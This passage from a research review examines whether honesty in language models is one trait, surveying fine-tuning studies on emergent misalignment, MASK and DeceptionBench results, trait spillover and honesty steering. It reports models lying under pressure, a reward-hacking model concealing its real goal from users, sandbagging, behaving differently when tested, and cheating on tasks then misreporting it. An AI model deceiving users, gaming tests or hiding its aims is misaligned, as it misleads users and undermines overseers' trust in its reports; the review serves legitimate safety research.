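### Whether a trait can survive all this

Someone who defends a general honesty trait can accept every situation effect described above. Honest people also lie more when the truth costs more. A trait could simply be the amount of pressure a model can take before it lies, for example

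P(lie) = σ(pressure − honesty)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as before. Take two models with honesty levels of 1 and 3. At a pressure of 0, they lie 27% and 5% of the time. At a pressure of 2, they lie 73% and 27% of the time. The gap between them grows from 22 points to 46, which counts as a combined effect when measured in percentages, even though a single trait produced all four rates. In this model the order never changes, whatever the pressure. Evidence against a single trait therefore has to come from models that change places by more than chance would allow.

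A weak trait can also be hard to see in any one situation and still matter over many. If researchers draw two sets of k situations at random and average each model's lie rate over each set, the expected correlation between the two averages is

V_model / (V_model + V_combined / k)

where V_model is the variance of the model effects and V_combined is the variance of the combined effects and chance together. Suppose that V_combined is four times as large as V_model. Two single situations would then correlate at only 0.20, two sets of six at 0.60, and two sets of 20 at 0.83. This could reconcile the low correlations between Hartshorne and May's tests of schoolchildren with the modest general factor that Burton found in the same data. It could also apply to the weak correlations between MASK and other single tests, such as the one with faked answers to harmful requests.

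Another result from Ren and colleagues supports the view that honesty is a single trait. They had models choose between outcomes, some of which described honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, or dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models that placed more value on the honest outcomes tended to lie less on MASK, with a correlation of about −0.52. Similar prompts alone don't explain the link, because choosing between described outcomes is very different from writing a press statement. But the correlation is between stated preferences and lying, not between two kinds of lying.

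The role-play study counts against this defence because the models' ranking changed between situations, but it measured flattery, not lying. Ren and colleagues broke down their lying results by type of pressure but averaged them over models. Separate results for each model would settle whether the ranking also changes for lying. Even if the defence is right, a trait that shows up only over many situations is little help to someone who needs to know whether a model will lie in one of them.

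### Suspecting a test

Models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, and some tests are easier to recognise than others. Suppose a model lies 5% of the time when it suspects a test and 40% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of cases in one situation and 20% in another, its lie rates will be 12% and 33%. The difference would come entirely from how realistic the prompts were, even though it would look like an effect of pressure to lie. If models also differ in how well they recognise tests, suspicion could change how they rank on honesty.

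To limit this problem, Ren and colleagues excluded obvious fiction from MASK and avoided placeholder names such as "John Doe", which can make a prompt look like a test. These precautions make models less likely to suspect a test, but they don't measure how often models did.

Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. A hunt for a hidden string looks like an exercise, yet every model that AISI tested cheated in some runs. A model might take the rules less seriously because it regards the task as a game. Researchers would miss many cases of suspicion if they relied on reading a model's reasoning, because the reasoning in AISI's tests often left out the cheating itself. They could instead change only the cues that suggest a test, keep the reason to lie the same, and see whether the model lies more or less often.

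## What happens when models are trained to deceive or give bad answers

The simplest way to test whether bad behavior in one area spreads to others is to fine-tune a model on examples of it. In several experiments, models trained on insecure code or wrong medical advice later lied more in situations unrelated to programming or medicine. In other experiments, models learned to deceive people about one subject but stayed accurate about the rest.

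### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

The best-known case of emergent misalignment comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who released their results in 2025 and published them in Nature in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws that users had not asked for and did not warn them. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report on the study, the original model hardly ever wrote insecure code, while the retrained one did so more than 80% of the time. The retrained model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. One such answer suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband could hire someone to kill him.

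Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe two control experiments from the original study. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it wrote the same insecure code, but users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither version made the model misbehave broadly on the standard questions, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. The assistant also had to give it to users who weren't expecting it, which is arguably already deception by omission.

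The 20% figure counts bad answers to open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" A bad answer may offer harmful advice or an extreme opinion without containing any lie, so the figure doesn't measure how often the models lie. There is less evidence on deception. Betley and colleagues found that the retrained models lied about factual questions and that their accuracy on TruthfulQA fell to 47.4%, but that fall could come from changed beliefs as well as from lying.

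Owain Evans, who worked on the insecure code study, describes a clearer case of lying in an interview with Qureshi (2026). Anthropic trained a model in a realistic setting where it learned to cheat on coding tasks, and it became misaligned more broadly. In some cases, when a user asked about its goals, the model wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that people would dislike this. It then told the user that its goal was to be a helpful, harmless assistant. Training that rewarded cheating on code had also led the model to lie about its goals, although Evans gives only examples and doesn't say how often this happened.

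### Wrong answers and lying under pressure

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested whether training models on bad answers in one field makes them lie in others. They fine-tuned three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 32B, on about 5,000 programming tasks, 10,000 mathematics problems or 7,000 medical questions. Each set had three versions, with correct, subtly wrong or severely wrong answers. Comparing the versions separates the effect of wrong answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself. They later added sets on finance and law.

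They then ran three of MASK's six types of pressure. The most informative is the one in which the prompt supplies the facts, because the result does not depend on what the model knew beforehand. These are the honesty scores for the two Qwen models after correct and after severely wrong training answers:

| Subject of training | Qwen2.5 7B, correct | Qwen2.5 7B, wrong | Qwen3 32B, correct | Qwen3 32B, wrong |
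|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 43.1% | 53.3% | 35.4% | 28.5% |
| Mathematics | 62.8% | 36.5% | 37.6% | 20.1% |
| Medicine | 74.5% | 32.5% | 19.8% | 27.0% |
| Finance | 64.2% | 18.2% | 39.1% | 12.8% |
| Law | 65.7% | 16.8% | 39.1% | 9.5% |

Honesty fell in eight of the ten comparisons, often by far more than chance could explain. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 49% to 15% after training on wrong financial answers and from 53% to 12% after training on wrong legal ones. This is good evidence of spillover, because nobody in the training examples had asked for wrong answers, and getting a legal question wrong is very different from lying to a customer about a product. Finance and law may have had the largest effects because many of MASK's scenarios take place in business or public life.

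On invented statistics, Qwen2.5 7B scored 50% before any fine-tuning. It scored between 2% and 9% after training on wrong answers in code, mathematics or medicine, and between 9% and 15% after training on correct answers. The results for correct answers show that most of the fall came from fine-tuning itself. One possible reason is that models trained on direct answers evade less, and MASK does not count an evasion as a lie.

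Hu and colleagues also used DeceptionBench, which compares a model's written reasoning with its final answer in 180 scenarios. An answer counts as deceptive when it contradicts the model's belief but the reasoning agrees with that belief. Llama 3.1 8B gave deceptive answers in 34.5% of cases after fine-tuning on severely wrong medical data, 22.2% after fine-tuning on correct medical data, and 26.9% with no fine-tuning.

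DeceptionBench covers five kinds of deception, so it can show whether they move together. With two models and three subjects (code, mathematics and medicine), there are six comparisons between severely wrong and correct training:

| Kind of deception | Comparisons in which it rose | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 6 of 6 | +12 points |
| Strategic deception | 6 of 6 | +9 points |
| Evading an honest answer | 4 of 6 | +5 points |
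| Sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) | 2 of 6 | −1 point |
| Evaluation faking (behaving differently for a test) | 1 of 6 | −4 points |

The last two rows are noisy, because a single scenario changes the evaluation faking rate by about 6 points. Still, the pattern resembles Petrova and Burden's loadings, which were high for strategic deception and flattery and low for sandbagging and behaviour under suspected testing. Results from two quite different methods therefore suggest that flattery and strategic deception are related, and that behaviour in tests is less closely related to either.

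### Small doses and biased users

Hu and colleagues mixed bad medical answers into 10,000 ordinary examples of following instructions, and claim that 1% of bad data, or about 100 answers, can cut honesty by more than 20%. The claim holds for Qwen2.5 7B on MASK's given facts. The model's score was 58.8% before this training and fell by about 15 points, a relative drop of about 25%. It was also more than 30% lower than the score of a control model trained only on the ordinary examples.

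Llama 3.1 8B was less sensitive. With 1% bad data, its honesty score was 50.4%, about 12 points below the control (62.8%) but slightly above the untrained model (47.8%). The control is the better baseline because the bad data is the only difference.

The effect on DeceptionBench varied more. Qwen2.5 7B's deception rate rose from 18.9% in the control to 22.8% with 2% bad data and 26.3% with 20%. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear rise until bad data reached 30%. When Hu and colleagues used a different set of ordinary examples, Qwen2.5 7B's rate was 25.2% without bad data and between 19.2% and 25.4% with it. Its honesty on MASK's given facts did fall, however. A small amount of bad data can evidently cause measurable dishonesty, but 1% is not a general threshold.

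In another experiment, which used no deliberately wrong answers, Hu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B act as a therapist for users played by GPT-4o mini. In one of the 50 scenarios, an office worker with a history of alcoholism has a strong urge to drink after work. The simulated users rated the replies, and biased users could give high ratings to replies that supported a harmful wish. The researchers then trained Llama on the 10,000 highest-rated conversations.

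The deception rate was 27.9% when no users were biased, 30.5% when 10% were and 36.5% when all were. Hu and colleagues emphasise the result at 10%, but that increase amounts to about five scenarios out of 180, and the rate fell to 28.8% when 20% of users were biased. The overall upward trend is more persuasive. Flattery rose from 23% to 37%, as expected when users reward agreement, and strategic deception rose from 29% to 38%.

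A second training method also taught the model to avoid replies like those in the lowest-rated conversations. When all the users were biased, this method raised sandbagging from 39% to 61% and left strategic deception almost unchanged. If these differences are not noise, the kind of dishonesty that spreads depends on the training method as well as on what developers reward.

### Lying and other bad behaviour

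A model that lies more after bad training may have become worse in every way. The models trained on insecure code lied, but they also gave dangerous advice and praised Nazis. Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) found in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* that models trained to give misleading answers to trivia questions also became more toxic. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's average toxicity score rose from 0.18 to 0.26, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 0.20 to 0.32. These averages use only the most toxic of ten replies to each prompt, so they measure worst-case toxicity.

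Testing whether dishonesty changes separately from other harmful behavior requires measuring both in the same models. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) did so in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The "Dark Triad" is psychologists' name for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). They fine-tuned seven models on answers to personality questionnaires, always choosing the answer that scored highest for a trait. The training sets ranged from only 36 items for Machiavellianism to about 140 for all three traits combined.

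They then gave the models a six-round game in which a sender knows the possible payoffs and a receiver does not. In three rounds, lying raises the sender's payoff and lowers the receiver's. In the other three, the truth helps the receiver at little or no loss to the sender. The deceptive-lies scale counts lies in the first kind of round, from 0 to 3. Untrained models averaged 1.03 (about 34% of their chances), and models trained on all three traits averaged 1.44 (48%). Models trained for narcissism lied most, averaging 1.62 (54%).

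The researchers also described dilemmas with a harmful option. The last column below covers those in which ordinary moral rules and the overall consequences both count against the harm:

| Training | Selfish lies, out of 3 | Helpful truths, out of 3 | Harmful option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 2.41 | 22.3% |
| Machiavellianism | 1.43 | 2.23 | 54.0% |
| Psychopathy | 1.53 | 2.02 | 50.2% |
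| Narcissism | 1.62 | 1.81 | 40.3% |
| All three | 1.44 | 2.31 | 44.3% |

Lying and harm both increased in every trained group, but not in proportion. Among the models trained for a single trait, those that accepted the most harm told the fewest selfish lies. The differences in lying between the trained groups are small enough to be due to chance, so this pattern only weakly suggests that lying has a separate cause. It is clearer that dishonesty was not the main change. When given the chance to lie, models trained on all three traits did so about 14 percentage points more often than untrained models, but they chose the harmful option 22 points more often. They also described themselves as less empathetic.

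The two kinds of honesty in the game also responded differently. The type of training accounted for 32% of the variance in selfish lies but only 5% of the variance in helpful truths. Training may have made models more selfish, and so more likely to lie when it benefits them, rather than much more inclined to say false things in general.

Emergently misaligned models can still be candid about themselves. Dubiński and colleagues cite later work by Vaugrante and others in which such models rated themselves as more harmful, though a thoroughly dishonest model would have a reason to deny it. The models' self-ratings fell again after corrective training.

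These results fit the factor analyses, which gave no sign of a separate honesty factor, but they can't rule one out. Hu and colleagues measured several kinds of dishonesty without comparable measures of other harms, and the insecure code study concentrated on other harms. A better experiment would train models on one kind of lie, then compare the change in other lies with the change in equally common faults that involve no deception.

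### Lies or changed beliefs

A model trained on wrong medical answers might know the right answer and withhold it, or it might now treat the wrong one as true. Only the first is dishonest. MASK can distinguish the two in principle by comparing a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, but training can also change the neutral answers. A model that now gives the same false answer in both cases counts as honest, and losing a consistent belief also raises a model's honesty score.

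Something like this probably happened in MASK's disinformation cases. Qwen3 32B's honesty score was 28% before fine-tuning, 75% after correct medical training and 100% after severely wrong medical training. Training on dangerous medical advice is unlikely to have made the model perfectly honest. It may have lost its stable beliefs, started giving the same false answers everywhere or evaded the requests, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. In other cases, the score was lower after harmful training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.2% on disinformation after training on correct code and 36.8% after training on insecure code.

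The prompts that supply the facts avoid most of this problem. The model does not need to remember anything, so training on wrong medical information can't have removed the relevant knowledge. Training could have made it worse at reading the prompt, but Hu and colleagues found that scores on general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed in the models trained on mixed data. Lulla and colleagues' game has the same advantage, because it tells the model the payoffs. In both cases, the models seem to make more false statements because they are more willing to.

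Even then, the model may not have intended to deceive anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, not what it believes, and that crude attempts to train models to lie may produce only simple deception. The trained model could give the false answer by reflex in certain circumstances, without any strategy for misleading people. The Anthropic example is stronger evidence of a strategy, since the model stated in its reasoning both its real goal and why it was concealing it. Using a model's internal activity to read what it represents as true would be a more direct check on its beliefs.

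### Deception confined to a subject or cue

Vaugrante and colleagues showed that deception can also stay within a chosen subject. They trained models to mislead people about one of five subjects, such as geography or music, and tested them on all five. An answer counted as deceptive if it was wrong and the original model had answered the same question correctly:

| Model | Deceptive answers on the chosen subject | Deceptive answers on other subjects |
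|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45.3% | 4.4% |

Some of the errors on other subjects may be ordinary mistakes, so the true spillover could be even smaller. For GPT-4o, the error rate on other subjects was less than a twentieth of the rate on the chosen one. The ratio was much higher in the insecure code study, though that study used different measures. Its model wrote flawed code over 80% of the time and misbehaved on about 20% of unrelated questions, or about a quarter as often.

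The containment result covers only false answers to factual questions. A model that misleads people about geography and answers accurately about music could still have become more willing to flatter users or write false press statements. Vaugrante and colleagues found more toxicity after deceptive training, but in separately trained models, so it is unclear whether the models trained to mislead about a single subject also became more toxic.

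Dubiński and colleagues varied both the subject and the context of the questions they asked a fine-tuned model. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with an undisclosed poisonous ingredient, while the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA matched that of the original model. But it gave some bad advice when questions mentioned fishing or the sea, even if they weren't about food. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were misaligned.

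The same thing happened with insecure code. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary conversations, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. But the rate was 25% when a system prompt asked for answers in a format used for programming, though the questions were still about things like money and boredom. In models trained on insecure code alone, the rate also rose from 20% to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

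A cue therefore limits when the model misbehaves but does not keep the misbehaviour narrow. Dubiński and colleagues report that once the cue is present, models give harmful advice, endorse extreme views and deceive people about topics unrelated to the training. A model could have a broadly dishonest character in one context and a normal one in another, which is compatible with the persona account as Marks and colleagues state it. The finding does not fit a single honesty disposition that operates in every context, or a collection of unconnected habits.

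In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give confident wrong answers to trivia questions. The system prompt asked for these wrong answers and told the model to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. Yet when the researchers asked the standard open-ended questions under the same prompt, 11.6% of the answers were misaligned if the model had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on answers written by Qwen3 32B. The model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers when the prompt asked for right answers instead.

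This partly supports the prediction that requested lies do less damage, because the model behaved badly only when the request was present. But its bad behaviour went beyond what was requested. Giving the model an innocent explanation for the lies reduced the damage. In a similar experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time after training on the wrong answers alone, and 3.1% after training that included the reasoning behind them, such as the user wanting an incorrect answer.

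Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they retested models trained on legitimate requests for insecure code, using questions that mentioned preparing material for a class. GPT-4.1's rate of misaligned answers rose from almost zero to 7.1%, while GPT-4o's reached only 0.3%. The original control had therefore missed a weaker effect in at least one model.

The cues that trigger bad behaviour can be hard to predict. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that called it a malicious assistant, which reduced bad behaviour under ordinary conditions. But telling the trained model to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI" made it give misaligned answers. The instruction did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. A request for honesty can therefore trigger bad behaviour if training happened to connect the two.

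Ordinary safety tests can miss such effects because a model can look honest in the setting where its developers corrected it but still be dishonest elsewhere. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the Anthropic team behind the cheating experiment gave its model further safety training on chat conversations. The misbehaviour disappeared in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some measures in tests where the model carried out tasks on its own.

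### From trained models to ordinary ones

Even strong spillover in these experiments would not show that differences in honesty between released models come from a single trait. Alcohol makes people both clumsier and more talkative, but it doesn't follow that clumsy people talk more when sober. Similarly, fine-tuning on bad answers could increase both lying and flattery even if released models differ in the two for unrelated reasons.

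Developers train assistants to be honest, polite and careful at the same time, and bad fine-tuning may undo all of this training at once. Honesty and harmlessness would then fall together because they are equally easy to damage, even if no common disposition connects them. Honesty about statistics fell sharply even after fine-tuning on correct answers, which shows that a model's earlier training can be fragile. This general fragility does not explain the whole effect, because severely wrong answers usually did more damage than correct ones, but wrong answers could also be better at undoing earlier training.

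Evans favours the persona account but says that nobody has a full explanation and that neural networks can learn very specific behaviours. Experiments by Vaugrante and colleagues confirm that they sometimes do.

Many of the strongest effects came from models fine-tuned only on bad examples, so they may apply less well to ordinary models, whose training combines mostly good data with occasional bad examples or flawed rewards. The experiments that mixed good and bad data are closer to ordinary training. They suggest that a released model could behave honestly in most settings and badly in a few that resemble the flawed part of its training. AISI found that models cheat in hacking tests and report unreliably on it afterwards, which could be an example, although its results don't show where the behaviour came from.

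Hu and colleagues' training results agree with Petrova and Burden's correlations, which makes a common cause of flattery and strategic deception more plausible. This agreement is the best reason to think the experiments reveal something about ordinary models. The evidence is still indirect, because the correlations could simply reflect how thoroughly each developer trains against both behaviours. Researchers could test the link by giving many copies of one model small amounts of different flawed training, then checking whether the copies that flatter more also lie more under the same conditions.

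## What happens when honesty and other good traits are trained

Training on bad examples can make a model lie more in unrelated settings, but this may only show that good behaviour is easy to damage. Training for good behaviour is a more demanding test, since a model is unlikely to become more honest just by losing some of its earlier training. In an experiment at OpenAI, rewarding a set of good traits improved scores on outside tests of honesty and on most other measures of good behaviour. In experiments that induced one trait at a time, a broad measure of honesty and humility rose and fell with cooperation and rule-following, while flattery rose and fell with narcissism.

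### Rewarding fifteen traits at once

After analyzing OpenAI's released models, Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a training experiment. They gave two copies of a model the same amount of RL, one on OpenAI's standard mixture of tasks and the other on the same mixture with 5% replaced by invented conversations. These conversations covered twelve fields, including medicine, law and business, and rewarded fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness about uncertainty and willingness to accept correction. In a scientific analysis, for example, a truthful answer had to separate measured results from assumed ones.

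The copy trained on these traits did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After a correction for multiple tests, 30 gains and three losses were statistically significant. Scores improved on both MASK and DeceptionBench. MASK scores honesty separately from accuracy, so better knowledge alone can't explain the gain there, but more evasive answers could.

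In a narrower version of the experiment, all the added conversations were about health. The resulting model still did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663, and its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, both significant differences. Its score on a general test of misalignment improved from 0.840 to 0.877, which could be chance (p = 0.27). If each habit had a separate cause, rewarding good conduct in health conversations should have had little effect on cheating at programming.

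The reward mattered more than the conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the full set of conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the good traits improved seven.

The model may also have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. To check this, the researchers looked at 16 evaluations that use real conversations with users. The trained model did better on 14 of them, and its average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points. Its average gain across all 53 evaluations was 9.1 points, so it must have gained about 11.5 points on average on the other 37. The difference could mean that the model behaves better when it suspects a test, or that ordinary conversations left less room for improvement.

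### Honesty or general good behaviour

Because the training rewarded fifteen traits together, the results can't show whether training for honesty alone would improve anything else. There is no sign that honesty improved more than other good behaviour. On new conversations like those in the training data, truthfulness rose from 0.371 to 0.542, and openness about assumptions and uncertainty rose from 0.323 to 0.467. These were the smallest absolute gains among the seven traits the researchers measured, but the proportional gains, about 45%, were similar to those for most of the others.

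Refusals complicate the outside tests. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. More refusals can raise a model's honesty score without making its answers any more truthful. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the two models on cases that neither refused. These are some of the scores, with higher numbers indicating better behaviour:

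| Evaluation | Baseline | Trained on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (similar to the training data) | 0.377 | 0.544 |
| Not cheating on impossible programming tasks | 0.145 | 0.364 |
| Medical questions | 0.338 | 0.417 |
| Avoiding deceptive use of tools | 0.050 | 0.122 |
| Avoiding deception in tasks with images | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Avoiding scheming | 0.549 | 0.551 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.613 | 0.610 |

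The average gain was about 0.02 on the four outside tests of deception and scheming, compared with about 0.08 on the other nine outside tests in the same comparison. Truthfulness therefore improved a lot in conversations like those in the training data and hardly at all in most tests of deception, as the context-specific account predicts.

This comparison probably understates how much the training improved honesty, because it leaves out cases where the model went from deceiving to refusing, and refusing to take part in a deception can be the honest choice. The breakdown also doesn't cover MASK, DeceptionBench or the health-only model, so some of the gains there may come from more truthful answers. Still, more frequent refusal probably accounts for a good part of the improvement on tests of deception.

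The researchers found no sign that the trained model had become better at hiding its misbehaviour. They had another model read its reasoning and flag misconduct. On the scheming test, misconduct fell from 68.0% to 39.4%, while the other model's accuracy, measured as the product of its success rates on cases with and without misconduct, rose from 0.740 to 0.907.

A trait should also persist under contrary prompts and further training. When Jagadeesh and colleagues prompted the models to act as a bad doctor, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. When they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, the score on the general test of misalignment fell by 0.08 for the model trained on good traits and by 0.36 for a model that had not been through this round of RL. A long period of RL on any tasks might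 have given similar protection, and none of these measures is specific to honesty.

### Inducing one trait at a time

Hunter and colleagues avoided bundling traits together by inducing each of 24 traits separately. They used Qwen3.5-9B, both before and after its assistant training, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They induced traits in four ways, though not every model received all four: asking for the trait in a system prompt, putting eight examples of it in the prompt, fine-tuning the model on 50 examples, and using RL with an LLM judge's score for the trait as the reward. The judge then scored each altered model on all 24 traits.

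They define the spillover from trait A to trait B as

S(A → B) = (score on B after inducing A) − (score on B before)

Before subtracting, they convert each judge score from 0 to 100 into a proportion, p = (score + 0.5) / 101, and then into log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]. This stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 99 (about 2.04 in log-odds) counts for nearly as much as a rise from 50 to 90 (about 2.15). Finally, they average over the test questions and divide by the standard deviation to make different traits comparable.

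In the median run, the other traits changed by an average of 0.27 times as much as the intended trait, counting changes in either direction. This ratio was similar across methods and models, ranging from 0.20 to 0.31. Stronger training on the intended trait usually changed the other traits more, with a correlation of 0.45.

Some of this spillover has nothing to do with the intended trait. Because the ratio ignores direction, random changes add to it instead of cancelling out. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on examples chosen to express no trait, and its scores shifted about half as much as they did in typical spillover. Researchers who train a model for honesty and find changes in other traits therefore need to compare them with the changes from neutral training. Each run also used a single random seed, so any one figure could be partly due to chance.

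### Where honesty and flattery fall

The same data allow a factor analysis in which every model being compared is an altered version of one original. Correlations between released models partly reflect how careful each developer was, but that can't affect these results. For each original model, Hunter and colleagues analysed 19 traits across 73 to 89 altered versions. They found three factors that were very similar in all three models:

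| Factor | Traits with the highest loadings |
|---|---|
| Self-promotion and risk | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), taste for risk (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), flattery (0.73) |
| Kindness | Agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), punitiveness (−0.68) |
| Honesty and rules | Honesty-humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) |

The labels in the first column are descriptive, since Hunter and colleagues name the factors after the traits that load on them most.

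Flattery loaded mainly on the factor with narcissism. If it were mainly a form of dishonesty, it should have loaded strongly and negatively on the factor with honesty-humility. This result also differs from the role-play experiment by Shah and colleagues, in which more agreeable characters usually flattered more. An agreeable character may flatter to be kind, while training a model to be grandiose may also make it exaggerate other people's merits.

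The evidence for two separate traits is weaker than the table suggests. Hunter and colleagues used a rotation that forces the factors to be uncorrelated, so the analysis couldn't have produced correlated honesty and flattery factors. A loading of 0.73 also accounts for only 53% of the variance in flattery, so flattery could still have a sizable correlation with honesty-humility through the other factors. The number of factors also depends on the sample. When the researchers used only versions fine-tuned to raise a trait, the data supported just one or two.

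The honesty scale is also a problem because it measures honesty-humility, which in psychology includes modesty and a lack of greed. A model can therefore score badly by boasting, even if it says nothing it believes to be false. None of the 24 traits directly measures lying under pressure. The analysis shows that a mixture of honesty and humility is distinct from flattery, but lying and flattery could still be linked.

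Even so, the results are evidence against a single factor of good behaviour like the one Petrova and Burden found across released models. Kindness and honesty-humility loaded on separate factors, and good traits sometimes moved in opposite directions. Fine-tuning for cooperation made models less caring towards users (by 0.52 on the spillover scale) and more willing to comply with harmful requests (by 0.84).

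Hunter and colleagues also report that fine-tuning for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but fine-tuning for narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08, and fine-tuning for power-seeking lowered it by 0.04. If honesty-humility and narcissism were opposite ends of a single scale, training for either one should have clearly lowered the other. The figure of 0.59 presumably comes from only two of the three models, because supervised training for honesty-humility failed on Qwen3.5-9B, raising the trait by less than 0.2.

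One-sided effects were common with fine-tuning. Across pairs of traits, the effect of training A on B correlated only weakly with the effect of training B on A (0.18). With RL, the correlation was 0.56. Two traits might therefore seem to reflect one disposition under RL but not under fine-tuning.

### Predicting spillover from personality

According to the persona account, training selects a character, so traits that go together in people should also tend to move together in models. To test this, Hunter and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a list of known correlations between human traits and had it predict the spillover from each trait to each other trait. They compared these predictions with the spillover from fine-tuning, alongside several other ways of predicting it:

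| Prediction based on | Correlation with the observed spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking for the same trait | 0.58 |
| General drift | 0.58 |
| RL for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 |
| The models' own forecasts | 0.24 |

Human psychology therefore has some predictive value, and the correlation rises to 0.41 for the pairs of traits most strongly linked in people. Agreement between the models is only 0.69, which limits how well any single prediction for all models can do. But a correlation of 0.32 corresponds to only about 10% of the variance in the rankings. Claude also did no better when told to assume the persona account than when given no theory.

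General drift predicted spillover much better. Hunter and colleagues measure a trait's drift as its average change across all the runs that targeted other traits. Predicting this average regardless of which trait was trained gave a correlation of 0.58. Much of the spillover is therefore the same for almost any training. In Qwen3.5-9B, the changes were closely aligned with a return towards the model's traits before assistant training (a correlation of 0.88). After fine-tuning for other traits, the model showed less care for users and refused fewer harmful requests.

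Drift supports the worry that bad examples cause some of their broad harm by undoing the assistant's training rather than by teaching the model that it is a dishonest character. Drift also fits a loose version of the persona account, since the Assistant was only one of many characters the earlier model could play. But drift doesn't depend on which trait the examples express, so it gives no reason to think that honesty and other traits share a cause.

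The difference between training methods is more direct evidence against a strict persona account. If training for a trait simply selects characters who have it, fine-tuning and RL should have similar side effects, but the correlation between their side effects was only 0.42. A supporter could reply that the methods give the model different evidence about its character. The fine-tuning examples came mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their style may have suggested traits nobody meant to teach, whereas RL rewarded answers the model wrote itself. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of the data from those of the training, and conclude that the persona account points in the right direction but leaves much unexplained.

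### Steering towards honesty

Steering can test honesty more narrowly, because researchers can build the vector from examples that differ only in honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* used examples from 50 scenarios about admitting a failure. According to the system prompt, the model had made a specific mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a program, and the affected user then asked about it. Each prompt had two versions, which differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity during its answers and found the direction that best separated honest answers from dishonest ones.

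They then used this direction in three ways. The simplest added the same vector everywhere. The other two changed the activity only where it fell on the dishonest side of a boundary. "Steer-to-target" moved it to a fixed point on the honest side, and "steer-to-mirror" reflected it across the boundary, so the most dishonest-looking activity moved furthest.

The three methods raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score on MASK by more than 20 points and Qwen3.6-27B's from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%. The direction came from a model's reports on its own mistakes, yet steering with it also reduced lying in tasks such as writing false statements for someone else. This is good evidence of a link between two different kinds of lying. The link was uneven, since steering helped less with some types of pressure, such as those involving invented statistics.

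The direction may reflect how the model handles an instruction to deceive more than the model's own honesty, since such an instruction was the only difference between the paired prompts. In the researchers' own tests, Llama scored 24 out of 100 for honesty under a dishonest prompt. Steer-to-target raised the score to 77 when applied to both the prompt and the answer, but only to 42 when applied to the answer alone. The researchers suggest that steering the prompt weakens the instruction's influence before the model starts to reply. MASK excludes direct instructions to lie, but many of its prompts ask for a task that invites a false answer, so a similar effect could explain some of the gains on MASK.

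Steering also made models worse at a game of deception. In a text version of Among Us, a team of Llama impostors won 51% of games without steering, 20% with steer-to-mirror and 5% with steer-to-target. But steer-to-target lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 82.2% to 65.8%, so the impostors may have lost partly because the model was less capable. Steer-to-mirror lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, so the fall from 51% to 20% better reflects the effect of honesty.

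The clearest sign that honesty can move separately from other good behaviour comes from a model that the researchers first made worse. They fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, then steered it with the direction they had found in the original model:

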